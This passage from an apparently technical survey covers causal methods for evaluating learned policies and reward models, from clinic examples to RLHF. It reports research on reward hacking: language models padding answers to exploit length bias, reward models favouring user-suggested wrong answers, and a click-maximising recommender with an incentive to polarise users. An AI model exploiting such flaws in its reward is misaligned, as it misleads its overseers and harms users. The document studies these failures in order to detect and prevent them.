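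One objection is that the range is rarely narrow enough to show that a policy improves on current practice. Without a limit on the hidden cause's effect, the lower bound never exceeds the value of current practice, and even with a realistic limit it may not over ten decisions. The reply is that a wide range is often the correct answer. The hospital can see from it that its records cannot settle the question, which a single estimate from the same records would hide.

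A more serious objection is that there is no agreed way to choose Γ. In the hospital example, an analyst who chose 1.5 would calculate a lower bound of 0.65 for treating no one, just above the physicians' 0.64. The hospital would then stop treating patients, and its recovery rate would fall to 0.55.

Namkoong and colleagues suggest choosing Γ by asking the people who made the decisions. Analysts can also calibrate Γ against a recorded variable. Suppose the hospital has the blood test that classifies the severity of 80% of patients correctly. Physicians treated 68% of patients whose test indicated severe illness and 32% of the others, so the odds of treatment differ by a factor of 4.5. If an unrecorded factor could affect treatment decisions as much as this test does, the analysis cannot establish that treatment is harmful, because that conclusion fails at Γ = 1.69.

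Calibration would prevent the mistake here, but it would still understate the true Γ of 16. A hidden cause can be stronger than any recorded one, especially if physicians rely on what they see at the bedside. The *Survey* reports a study of real sepsis records in which the calibrated limit on the odds was between 1.4 and 2.5. Whether that is high enough depends on what was not recorded.

If the bounds do not justify deployment, the hospital can start recording the missing variable. If that variable is severity, a few months of the new records would allow an ordinary adjustment. In the clinic, recording age would not be enough, because the physician always follows the age rule.

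The clinic therefore needs an experiment. The hospital could also run one if nobody can measure severity reliably. Randomly assigning about 330 patients to treatment or no treatment would give the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the true difference between 70% and 55%.

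## Testing which features a policy responds to

Even an accurate estimate of a policy's value applies only to the conditions that produced the data. For example, a change of diet undermined the policy of giving a drug to patients with high blood pressure. To predict such a failure, an evaluator has to find out which features the policy responds to and whether those features will stay linked to the outcome.

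### The brake light

The term "causal confusion" comes from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy recorded actions without a reward. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two neural networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

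In the recordings, the light almost perfectly indicates whether the driver is braking, so the first network can copy the driver well by braking only when the light is on. But when that network drives the car, nothing turns the light on, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. The second network drives better even though it has less information.

Testing the networks on more recordings of the same driver would not reveal the problem, because the light predicts braking in those too. De Haan and colleagues point out a telltale symptom, which is that extra information improves a network's predictions but makes its driving worse. They cite results from a realistic driving simulator, where one of two otherwise identical networks also received the car's past positions:

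| Measure | With past positions | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the network's input in two control problems and three Atari games. The networks with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the networks without it, or never performed as well. In Pong, the networks with the extra input predicted the demonstrator's actions better but scored fewer points.

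The proposed remedy is to find the right features by acting:

1. Train one network to work with any subset of the features, by switching random features off during training and telling the network which ones are off.
2. Let the network act with different subsets, and record the total reward each time.
3. Use a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the reward.
4. Keep the subset with the highest estimated reward.

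The regression matters because the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature. The Pong version had 30 features, and so more than a billion subsets. The method found the correct features within tens of episodes on the two control problems, but it depends on having separate features. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the features of one control problem together, the reward fell from −137 to −145.

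### Habits that create their own correlations

An agent that learned online from rewards would not keep the brake-light habit, because the habit would make it crash during training. But it can keep a shortcut that never fails in training, and its own behaviour can create such a shortcut. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding*.

In the main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It receives a reward of 1 for the right goal and -1 for the wrong one, with a small penalty for each step. While the agent still moves at random, its position in the middle of the maze is unrelated to the signal. Once trained, it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, so the network can use the agent's position instead of the signal.

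Suau and colleagues then added a patch of ice that makes the agent slip from one path to the other. An agent that relies on position alone now heads for the wrong goal. In their definition, a policy confounds what the agent has learned if

average reward given (position, action) ≠ average reward given (do(position), action)

or if the same is true of the next state. Under the agent's usual policy, arriving at the green goal always earns 1. If something else puts the agent there, it earns 1 or loses 1, depending on the signal.

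This is compatible with Schulte and Poupart's argument that online learners can trust recorded frequencies, because their argument is about interventions on the agent's action, whereas the ice intervenes on the agent's position.

The habit is the best behaviour as long as the agent keeps to its usual paths, so further training does not remove it. Suau and colleagues tested two algorithms in three small mazes. PPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience, at first improved on the altered mazes and then got worse as it settled into a route. DQN, which also learns from stored older experience, kept doing well. In the maze with the signal, DQN's advantage shrank when it could store only the last 10,000 steps instead of 100,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in that maze, but random actions were not enough in one of the others.

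*Breaking Habits* (2025), which also studies policy confounding, notes that in imitation learning research the agent does not help create the misleading correlation. Because the agent's own behavior does help create it in policy confounding, an evaluator can't rule out the problem by checking the training environment for shortcuts before training starts.

### Changing the game

Policies trained on Pong often use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found this with a policy written as a readable decision tree, which based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may indicate the ball's position more reliably.

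To test ordinary neural networks for such shortcuts, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, altered the memory of Atari games while they were running. In their "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The average scores, on a scale from −21 to 21, were:

| Player | Original Pong | Lazy enemy |
| --- | --- | --- |
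| PPO, trained on the original | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO, trained with the lazy enemy | not reported | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | not reported | −20.1 |

The score of 18.1 shows that the altered game is not too hard for PPO. The first policy failed because it relied on something that had changed.

Other drops in the same study are harder to interpret. In Donkey Kong without the falling barrels, PPO's score fell from 3,480 to 0, but PPO also scored 0 when trained on that version. The policy had evidently not learned to reach the end of the level, but the drop doesn't show that it relied on the barrels. In a version of Boxing where the player can use only one arm, people's scores fell as well, so the game may simply have become harder.

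In a follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrated on changes that should make games easier, such as stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road. They also tested about 130 people across 15 games, who did better on 13 of the altered versions. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels coped with colour changes but did much worse on most changes to the gameplay.

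Each of these agents had learned a single game from scratch, so the results may not apply to large general-purpose models. But language models trained by reinforcement learning can learn shortcuts too. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code is useful. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a line that looked like an entry in a web index.

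Adding the cue to school mathematics problems raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a test of final answers would have almost missed the problem. For a model trained without the cue, adding it raised the search rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues found that the model learned such shortcuts only for web search, which it had learned to use well. Cues linked to code had little effect, and the model had made little progress on the mathematics problems in training. Shortcuts may therefore appear only as a policy becomes competent, which is a reason to repeat the test during training. The effect disappeared when Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary.

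### The test, step by step

The same test can be applied to any policy whose features an evaluator can list and change:

1. List every feature the policy receives, including any that nobody meant to supply, such as a dashboard light.
2. Mark in the causal diagram which features influence the outcome and which only correlate with it. For each of the latter, note what produces the correlation.
3. Change one feature in the policy's input, hold the others fixed and record how often the action changes.
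4. Run the policy in conditions where that feature really has changed, and record the change in value.
5. Retrain the policy without the suspect feature, and compare the two policies in ordinary and altered conditions.

The third step is an experiment on the policy alone. The evaluator sets the input, so hidden confounders cannot distort the result, and no patient is at risk. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this kind of test by writing a fixed policy as a structural causal model, with equations that determine the state from the features and the action from the state. The fourth step concerns the environment, so it needs a simulator, a trial or a causal model of that environment.

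In the drug example, blood pressure only correlates with survival. Changing the recorded reading changes the action for every patient, so the policy depends on it completely. Without the reading, the best policy is to treat no one:

| Policy | Survival now | Survival if everyone has high blood pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat patients with high blood pressure | 47% | 25% |
| Retrained without blood pressure | 40% | 40% |

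Removing the feature costs 7 percentage points today and saves 15 if the diet changes.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues made a similar comparison in a simulated control task. They gave their policy only the four core features and withheld eight spurious ones, which they replaced with noise in the test. Their claimed guarantee that the policy depends only on real causes holds only if someone has sorted the features correctly, which is much easier in a simulation than in a hospital.

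Changing the training data can work better than removing a feature. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, a white background appeared with horizontal pulls, so the robot often pulled horizontally when it saw white, even when it should have pulled vertically, and another book fell. It succeeded in 44% of attempts. Identifying the demonstrations responsible and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84%.

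In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tried to find useful records without knowing the shortcut in advance. They trained several value networks on the same data and chose records on which the networks disagreed. This reduced causal confusion with less training than choosing records at random, which also worked eventually. Neither method can help if the shortcut never fails in the data.

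### ReCCoVER

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, automated much of the test. They wanted to allow for features that are useful in some situations and misleading in others. For example, arm pain matters when a patient has an arm injury, but it should not decide the treatment of a heart attack. Their method works as follows:

1. Find the *critical states*, where the policy's expected future reward is higher than in any state it could reach next. These tend to come just before a large reward.
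2. Train one network to act with different subsets of the features, as de Haan and colleagues did.
3. In each critical state, set one feature to a new value. Keep the altered state only if the agent has rarely seen it. A state seen n times has a novelty of 1/√n, and the threshold is 0.9, so the agent can have seen it at most once.
4. Run the original policy and the subset policies from the altered state for a few steps.
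5. Flag the critical state if a subset policy earns much more than the original.

The comparison in the last step is needed because changing a feature can make a task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach. Every policy then fails, so the original policy's failure is not evidence of confusion.

In one test, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. A description of the passenger normally matches the destination, so a policy can use either. Gajcin and Dusparic made a policy rely on the description by scrambling the destination during training. ReCCoVER examined 16 critical states, with about nine alterations of each, and flagged four. In these four states, one for each possible destination, the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. After the researchers retrained the policy to use the destination once the passenger was on board, ReCCoVER flagged no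 states.

In the other test, a car had learned to copy the vehicle in front and ignore the traffic light. Of two critical states, ReCCoVER flagged the one in which the light was red but the vehicle in front kept going. It flagged nothing after the researchers corrected the policy.

These results show the method can find a shortcut that its designers planted, but finding an unknown one would be harder. Gajcin and Dusparic tried only four of the taxi's 32 possible feature subsets and three of the car's 64, and they decided by hand where to correct each policy. They also retrained the car alongside a vehicle that sometimes ran red lights, so better training data may explain part of the improvement. Because ReCCoVER examines only critical states, a policy that passes could still rely on a shortcut in other states.

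### Finding the steps that caused a failure

After a policy fails, the evaluator may have thousands of steps to examine. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to narrow the search when a policy does well in a simulator or a learned world model but worse in the real environment. At selected steps of the real run, the method replaces what happened with what the model predicts, then simulates the rest of the run and measures how the total reward changes.

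The effect of correcting one step can depend on which others are corrected, so the method uses *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Suppose correcting step A alone recovers 2 points, correcting step B alone recovers 3, and correcting both recovers 6. Step A adds 2 points if it is corrected first and 3 if it is corrected second, so its share is the average, 2.5. Step B's share is 3.5, and the two shares add up to 6.

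A long run has too many combinations of steps to try them all, so the method splits the run in half, discards any half with almost no effect, and repeats this on what is left. A run of 1,860 steps takes 11 rounds.

In one test, a Pong policy that normally scored 21 scored only 15 when the screen went black at 15 random moments. Two of the blackouts caused the whole loss. The first came at step 536, but the policy did not lose the point until step 600. The method found both blackouts, and needed 156 simulated runs for the longest version of the test. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for scoring input importance, explained none of the loss at that length, although LIME often succeeded on shorter runs.

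Li and colleagues also tested a neural network that had learned to simulate Pong imperfectly. Inserting an average of 2.7 real transitions into its predicted run was enough to reproduce the real result. When they chose the transitions by how wrong the predicted image looked, they needed 6.0, so the most visible errors were often not the ones that mattered to the result.

The method assumes that only a few steps matter and that their effects do not cancel out. It also needs a model that can restart from any state in the recorded run, which is hard to get outside games. It identifies the step that went wrong but not the feature responsible, so the evaluator would still have to go to step 536 and change the features there one at a time. Unlike ReCCoVER, it needs a run in which the policy has already done badly.

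### How to misread the results

Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can create a situation that never occurs, such as a patient with no pulse and normal blood pressure. A strange response from the policy may not matter in that case, unless a faulty sensor could produce those readings.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) raise the same objection to altering individual pixels, which can produce images that a game would never draw. They instead change the game's internal state and let the game draw the screen. But this can change more features than intended. Moving the player, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. The causal diagram helps by showing which features would change together if their common cause changed.

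Changing one feature at a time can fail to show that a policy uses it if another feature carries the same information. Suppose a policy gives a drug when either of two monitors shows low blood pressure. If both readings are low and the evaluator raises only one, the policy still gives the drug because the other is low. The evaluator could wrongly conclude that the policy ignores blood pressure. Retraining without one monitor would change little for the same reason. The evaluator should therefore change features that share a cause in the diagram together as well as separately.

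In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl instead of for the cup. The researchers had people attach markers to the important objects and describe what they were doing during the demonstrations. Robots trained this way did better in unfamiliar versions of the tasks than robots that had to work out the important features themselves.

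A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) point out that in Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the policy appears to track the ball. The maps show that the opponent's paddle affects the output, but not that the policy uses it instead of the ball.

Atrey and colleagues tested the common belief that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at tunnels through the wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlight the tunnels, but when the researchers moved the tunnel by reflecting the bricks, the highlighting did not follow it. They also examined 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses to test with experiments.

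A readable policy can suggest which features to test. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a decision tree showed that an agent relied on the goal and some of the lava always being in the same places. The agent got stuck when they were moved, which confirmed this.

### When a non-cause is worth following

A feature that does not influence the outcome can still be worth using, as symptoms are for physicians. Consider a walker who takes an umbrella whenever a barometer's needle is low. The needle does not cause rain, but low air pressure moves the needle and tends to bring rain. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the needle is low on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Then

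P(rain | needle low) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79

P(rain | do(needle low)) = 0.30

The walker makes the right choice on 90% of days. Without the barometer, the best rule would be never to take an umbrella, which is right on 70%.

Suppose the walker moves to a mountain village where it rains just as often. Air pressure is lower at high altitude, so the needle is always low. The walker takes an umbrella every day, which is the right choice only on the 30% of days when it rains. In the diagram, altitude has an arrow to the needle but none to rain, so we could have predicted the failure before the move.

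The evaluator should therefore ask what maintains each link and whether deployment will change it:

| Feature | What links it to the right action | What breaks the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake light | A person is doing the braking | The policy starts driving |
| Position in the maze | The agent takes its usual path | Ice moves the agent |
| Opponent's paddle | The opponent follows the ball | The opponent behaves differently |
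| Barometer | The needle responds to weather | The barometer moves uphill |

Relying on the brake light is unsafe because deploying the policy breaks the link between the light and the correct action. Relying on the opponent's paddle is reasonable if the opponent will never change.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out that a learner with no data from the new setting has to assume that some statistical relationships will carry over. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) describes a common way to make this assumption more specific: treat the difference between two settings as a change in a few causal mechanisms. An evaluator can then mark those mechanisms in the diagram and check which of the policy's features depend on them, though errors in the diagram can make the result wrong.

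The evaluator also has to weigh what a feature is worth now against the risk of losing the link. In the drug example, let p be the probability that everyone's blood pressure will rise. Keeping blood pressure in the policy gives higher expected survival if

0.47(1 − p) + 0.25p > 0.40

which is true when p is below about 0.32. The hospital's old records cannot supply p, because they all come from before the change of diet, but people who know the local population may be able to estimate it.

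## Testing whether the reward tracks the outcome people want

A policy can cause a high reward without producing the outcome people want, as with the clinic that rewards a lack of return visits. Designers can look for this problem before training by adding the agent's decision and its reward to the causal diagram.

### Which variables an agent gains by controlling

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyzes rewards with a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram contains decisions the agent makes, rewards it tries to maximize, and ordinary variables. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees the variable before choosing.

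In one of their examples, a recommender system chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. The diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → posts;
- original opinions → later opinions ← posts;
- posts → clicks ← later opinions.

The designers want posts that suit the user's interests. But the system could also get clicks by changing the user's opinions, for instance with posts that stir up strong emotions.

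Everitt and colleagues give two graphical tests. The first deletes arrows into the decision that carry no useful information. A variable can then have *value of control*, meaning that the agent would gain if it could set the variable freely, only if a directed path leads from it to the reward. The second test is for an *instrumental control incentive*, meaning that the agent gains by influencing the variable through its actual decision. This incentive can exist only if a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the reward.

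| Variable | Would control be useful? | Can the posts influence it? | Possible incentive to control it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original opinions | Yes | No | No |
| Model of the opinions | Yes | No | No |
| Later opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second test corrects the criterion in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019). *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this criterion overstated incentives because it counted events that the agent cannot bring about.

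### The recommender in numbers

Suppose that 20% of users start with polarized opinions, and that the system can show either hobby posts or political posts:

| Posts | Click rate, moderate users | Click rate, polarized users | Users polarized afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobby | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Political | 30% | 80% | 70% |

Hobby posts get a click rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. Political posts get 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.65, so a system that maximizes clicks shows political posts.

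To find out how much of the 0.65 comes from changing opinions, we can keep the political posts but give users the opinions they would have had after hobby posts. The click rate is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40, so political posts gain 25 percentage points by polarizing people. Without that gain, they would lose to hobby posts. Everitt and colleagues use the same comparison to define the incentive, which exists when, under every optimal policy, the expected reward would change if the variable alone responded to a different decision.

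The incentive depends on both the arrow from posts to later opinions and the arrow from later opinions to clicks. Designers can't stop posts from affecting people, but they can remove the second arrow by changing the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system would then compare 0.46 with 0.40 and choose hobby posts.

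With the change, the company gets 19 fewer clicks per 100 posts. The new reward also does not count changes that users would welcome, such as discovering a new interest.

The prediction has to describe users as they originally were. If the company trained its click model on people who had spent months reading political posts, the model would predict 65% for those posts and restore the incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post alone.

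Even without an incentive to polarize users, the system can still do so. If 40% of users were polarized at the start, political posts would have a higher predicted click rate than other posts (50% versus 42%), so the system would show them and polarize more users as a side effect.

### When the assumptions fail

The tests assume that the diagram is correct and that the agent is optimal. Suppose the company retrains its click model every week on new clicks. Posts change opinions, opinions change clicks, and clicks change the next week's predictions, so the agent again has an incentive to change opinions. Anyone testing a diagram that covers only one week would miss this path and wrongly approve the design.

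Everitt and colleagues note that designers often know the arrows because their own design choices determine them. This is true of the arrows into a reward the designers wrote, but less so of the arrows into and out of a user's mental state.

Even a correct diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. It would look the same whether political posts polarized 70% of users or one in a million, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram can't be used to compare the strength of incentives.

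The tests identify what a reward encourages, so they can be wrong about how an agent behaves if it is not optimal. A weak learner may never discover that it can change opinions, even when doing so would increase its reward. Another may keep polarizing users because it learned to under the old reward, although it no longer gains anything by it. An evaluator therefore still has to observe the trained policy.

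### Rewards learned from people's preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers of language models therefore train a *reward model* on pairs of answers for which someone has chosen the better one. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

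In the diagram, quality has an arrow to the person's rating. Length, flattery and formatting can also be associated with the rating, either through a direct arrow, because people like long or flattering answers, or because the attribute may share a cause with quality.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the second case. A hidden variable, engagement, improves an answer's content and also makes it longer, but ratings depend only on content. The learned reward still favours length. The reason is that a reward model measures content imperfectly, and length helps to fill in what it missed. If every random component has a variance of 1, including the model's measurement error, and the rating is twice the content, the best linear prediction is

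1.2 × measured content + 0.4 × length

The 0.4 makes predictions more accurate, but a language model can exploit it by padding its answers.

Attributes other than length can also mislead a reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold type. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where they scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. All five favoured wrong answers significantly more when the user suggested them, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest. The problem extends beyond text, since *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that learned rewards failed to produce the desired behaviour on three benchmark tasks.

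Two good attributes can also be hard to tell apart. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, report that truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. They trained reward models on data where the correlation was 0.6. The models predicted 67.8% of preferences correctly on similar data, but only 59.7% when the correlation was negative.

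The people who give the ratings can also cause confounding. Medical experts ask more technical questions than other users and may also prefer more technical answers. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used data in which some people judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, each on their own kind of prompt. When the quality being judged completely determined the kind of prompt, none of the three models they trained reached 55% accuracy on the opposite pairings of quality and prompt. Assigning prompts to people at random would remove this confounding.

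### Changing one attribute at a time

A *counterfactual pair* consists of two answers that differ in a single attribute. If the longer of two otherwise identical answers gets a higher score, the reward model is responding to length itself.

Human raters can judge the same pairs. If they also prefer the longer answer, the causal graph for the data has a direct arrow from length to rating. If only the reward model scores the longer answer higher, the model has probably learned a correlation.

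Making such pairs is difficult because an editor tends to change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews and found that it corrected typing errors without being asked. To test whether a reward model's scores depend on a review starting with a vowel, which they shouldn't, they added typing errors only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6, and GPT-4o's version, which started with a consonant and had no errors, scored −5.6. Comparing these two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

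Their solution is to rewrite the review a second time, restoring the vowel. This version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites are free of errors, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

The proof that this works on average assumes that the editor's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the edit, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the other attributes without interacting with it. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because lengthening an answer may add facts while shortening it may remove them.

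Reber and colleagues found that length affects the scores of several leading reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggests. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started penalizing complexity. But even a small effect on the score can matter if a language model learns to exploit it during training, which their method doesn't measure.

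### Reward models designed to ignore the wrong attributes

Several recent methods try to build this separation into training.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) group answers by length or another unwanted attribute, and penalize the reward model if its scores are distributed differently across the groups. They acknowledge that equal distributions are necessary for ignoring the attribute, but not sufficient. Whether they are necessary also depends on the causal diagram. If engagement makes answers both better and longer, a perfect reward would score long answers higher on average, and the penalty would remove useful information.

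The "conditional" version of their method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. It reduced bias most in some tests, but on film reviews that mentioned music, the language model trained with it recognized positive and negative reviews with 56% accuracy, compared with 74% using a standard reward model and 88% using the unconditional version.

**Training on edited answers.** *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method for training reward models. A language model lists attributes that should matter, such as factuality, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of those attributes. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also trains on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and learns to score them equally because neither is relevant, which teaches it to ignore unwanted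 attributes without anyone having to list them.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) presents CausalRM, a reward model that splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward only from the first. A second network predicts preferences from the other part, and CausalRM is trained to make those predictions fail.

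| Method | Measure | Standard reward model | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | Prompts for which all 50 sampled answers told the user they were right | 92.7% | 19.8% (conditional), 62.6% (unconditional) |
| Crome | Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| CausalRM | Accuracy lost after researchers planted a stock opening phrase | 11.4 points | 1.7 points |
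| CausalRM | Correct mathematics answers after reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 74.0% |

Crome also beat RRM, an earlier method based on modified data, which scored 82.5% on RewardBench. On another benchmark, which rewords answers or adds irrelevant text, Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change.

CausalRM's resistance to the planted phrase is harder to explain. The phrase appeared in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, so it predicted preferences in training. Removing predictive information from the second part should push the phrase into the first, which determines the reward, even though the first part is labeled "causal". An older method that only limits how much information the reward model keeps lost 4.0 points, so CausalRM's similar limit may account for much of its success.

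*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens the link from the intention behind the prompt to the reward by measuring how well the prompt can be predicted from the answer. This improved RewardBench accuracy by 3.6% on a model with 9 billion parameters.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty caused neither problem.

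A likely reason is that cautious phrases make answers longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. Lamparth and colleagues chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating it from the reward model's length bias, so the penalty may also have been too strong.

They prove that fixed benchmarks cannot reliably detect this problem. In their proof, the same change to the same reward model has four different results depending on which language model is trained with it. The change may work, work but strengthen another bias, strengthen another bias without improving quality, or just lower quality. The benchmark scores are identical in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer in it, because training produces new answers that the benchmark doesn't contain.

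RewardBench is a benchmark of this kind, so Crome's score on it doesn't show whether Crome removes biases or moves them. Crome's other tests are more informative. When researchers used reward models to pick the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better 45% of the time and the standard model's better 22% of the time, with the rest ties. CausalRM's mathematics results come from actual training, and the answers can be checked against correct ones. But neither test measured whether the answers became overconfident.

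Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models, or to select from their answers, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery, though any unmeasured attribute could still get worse.

### Rewarding the route to the answer

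A language model can also earn a reward for correct answers by guessing and then writing reasoning that had no influence on the guess. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, add a reward for influence along the intended path, from prompt to reasoning to answer. The method, CE-PO, works as follows:

1. Calculate how much tiny changes in the prompt's internal representation would affect the probability of the reasoning. Do the same for the effects of the reasoning and of the prompt on the answer.
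2. Shuffle the words and repeat the calculation, to find sensitivity that has nothing to do with meaning.
3. Remove that part and turn each of the three results into a score s between 0 and 1.
4. Combine the scores with a, the answer's similarity to the correct one:

R = (0.7a^p + 0.1s₁^p + 0.1s₂^p + 0.1s₃^p)^(1/p), with p = 0.2

The low value of p means that one very poor score pulls the whole reward down.

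In tests on five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the better version of CE-PO averaged about 2 to 8 percentage points higher across four reasoning benchmarks than the best model without it. However, the competing models were rewarded for similarity to the correct answer, which is a weak measure of correctness, so a stricter reward might have narrowed the gap.

The influence scores are themselves open to reward hacking. Without the shuffling step, answers grew until they reached the length limit. When the researchers left out any one of the three scores, average accuracy fell to 28–32%, below the untrained model's 44%. They also state that their sensitivity measure is an approximation, not a true causal effect. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer. An evaluator could test whether it did by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

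### Can anyone set "quality"?

All these diagrams contain a variable called quality, but nobody can set it directly. An editor might improve an answer by correcting a date, adding a warning or cutting a digression, and each change could affect the rating differently. Research on diet and heart disease had the same problem with total cholesterol.

The best reply is to use narrower attributes. "Correct the date" is a clear intervention, and "improve factuality" is at least clearer than "improve quality". Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable, since a different instruction to the editor changes a different attribute. They recommend reading the rewritten answers, but there is no correct version to compare them with. Some combinations of attributes may also almost never occur. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of answers that are both complete and very short.

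A second objection is that a language model used to edit answers can pass its own correlations on to the reward model. If it tends to make answers sound more confident when asked to make them more factual, a reward model trained on its edits will learn to reward confidence. Rewriting twice would not help, because this error depends on the direction of the edit.

With a weaker editor, Crome still outperformed a standard reward model on RewardBench, but its advantage fell from 6.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining advantage as a sign that the method does more than transfer the editor's knowledge to the reward model. That is plausible, but two editors can share the same bias, and so can the language models that often judge the results.

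Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers deliberately vary the attributes of answers when collecting preferences, instead of relying on whatever users happen to ask and receive. Developers could also have people check a sample of the edited pairs for unintended changes, starting with confidence and length.

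## A full case: policies for treating sepsis

Sepsis contributes to more than 270,000 deaths a year in the United States. In septic shock, when sepsis lowers a patient's blood pressure dangerously, doctors give fluid into a vein and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Because doctors disagree about how much to give and when, and intensive care units record a lot of data, sepsis has become a popular problem for offline learning. But doctors base these treatments partly on things they notice at the bedside and never record.

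### The AI Clinician

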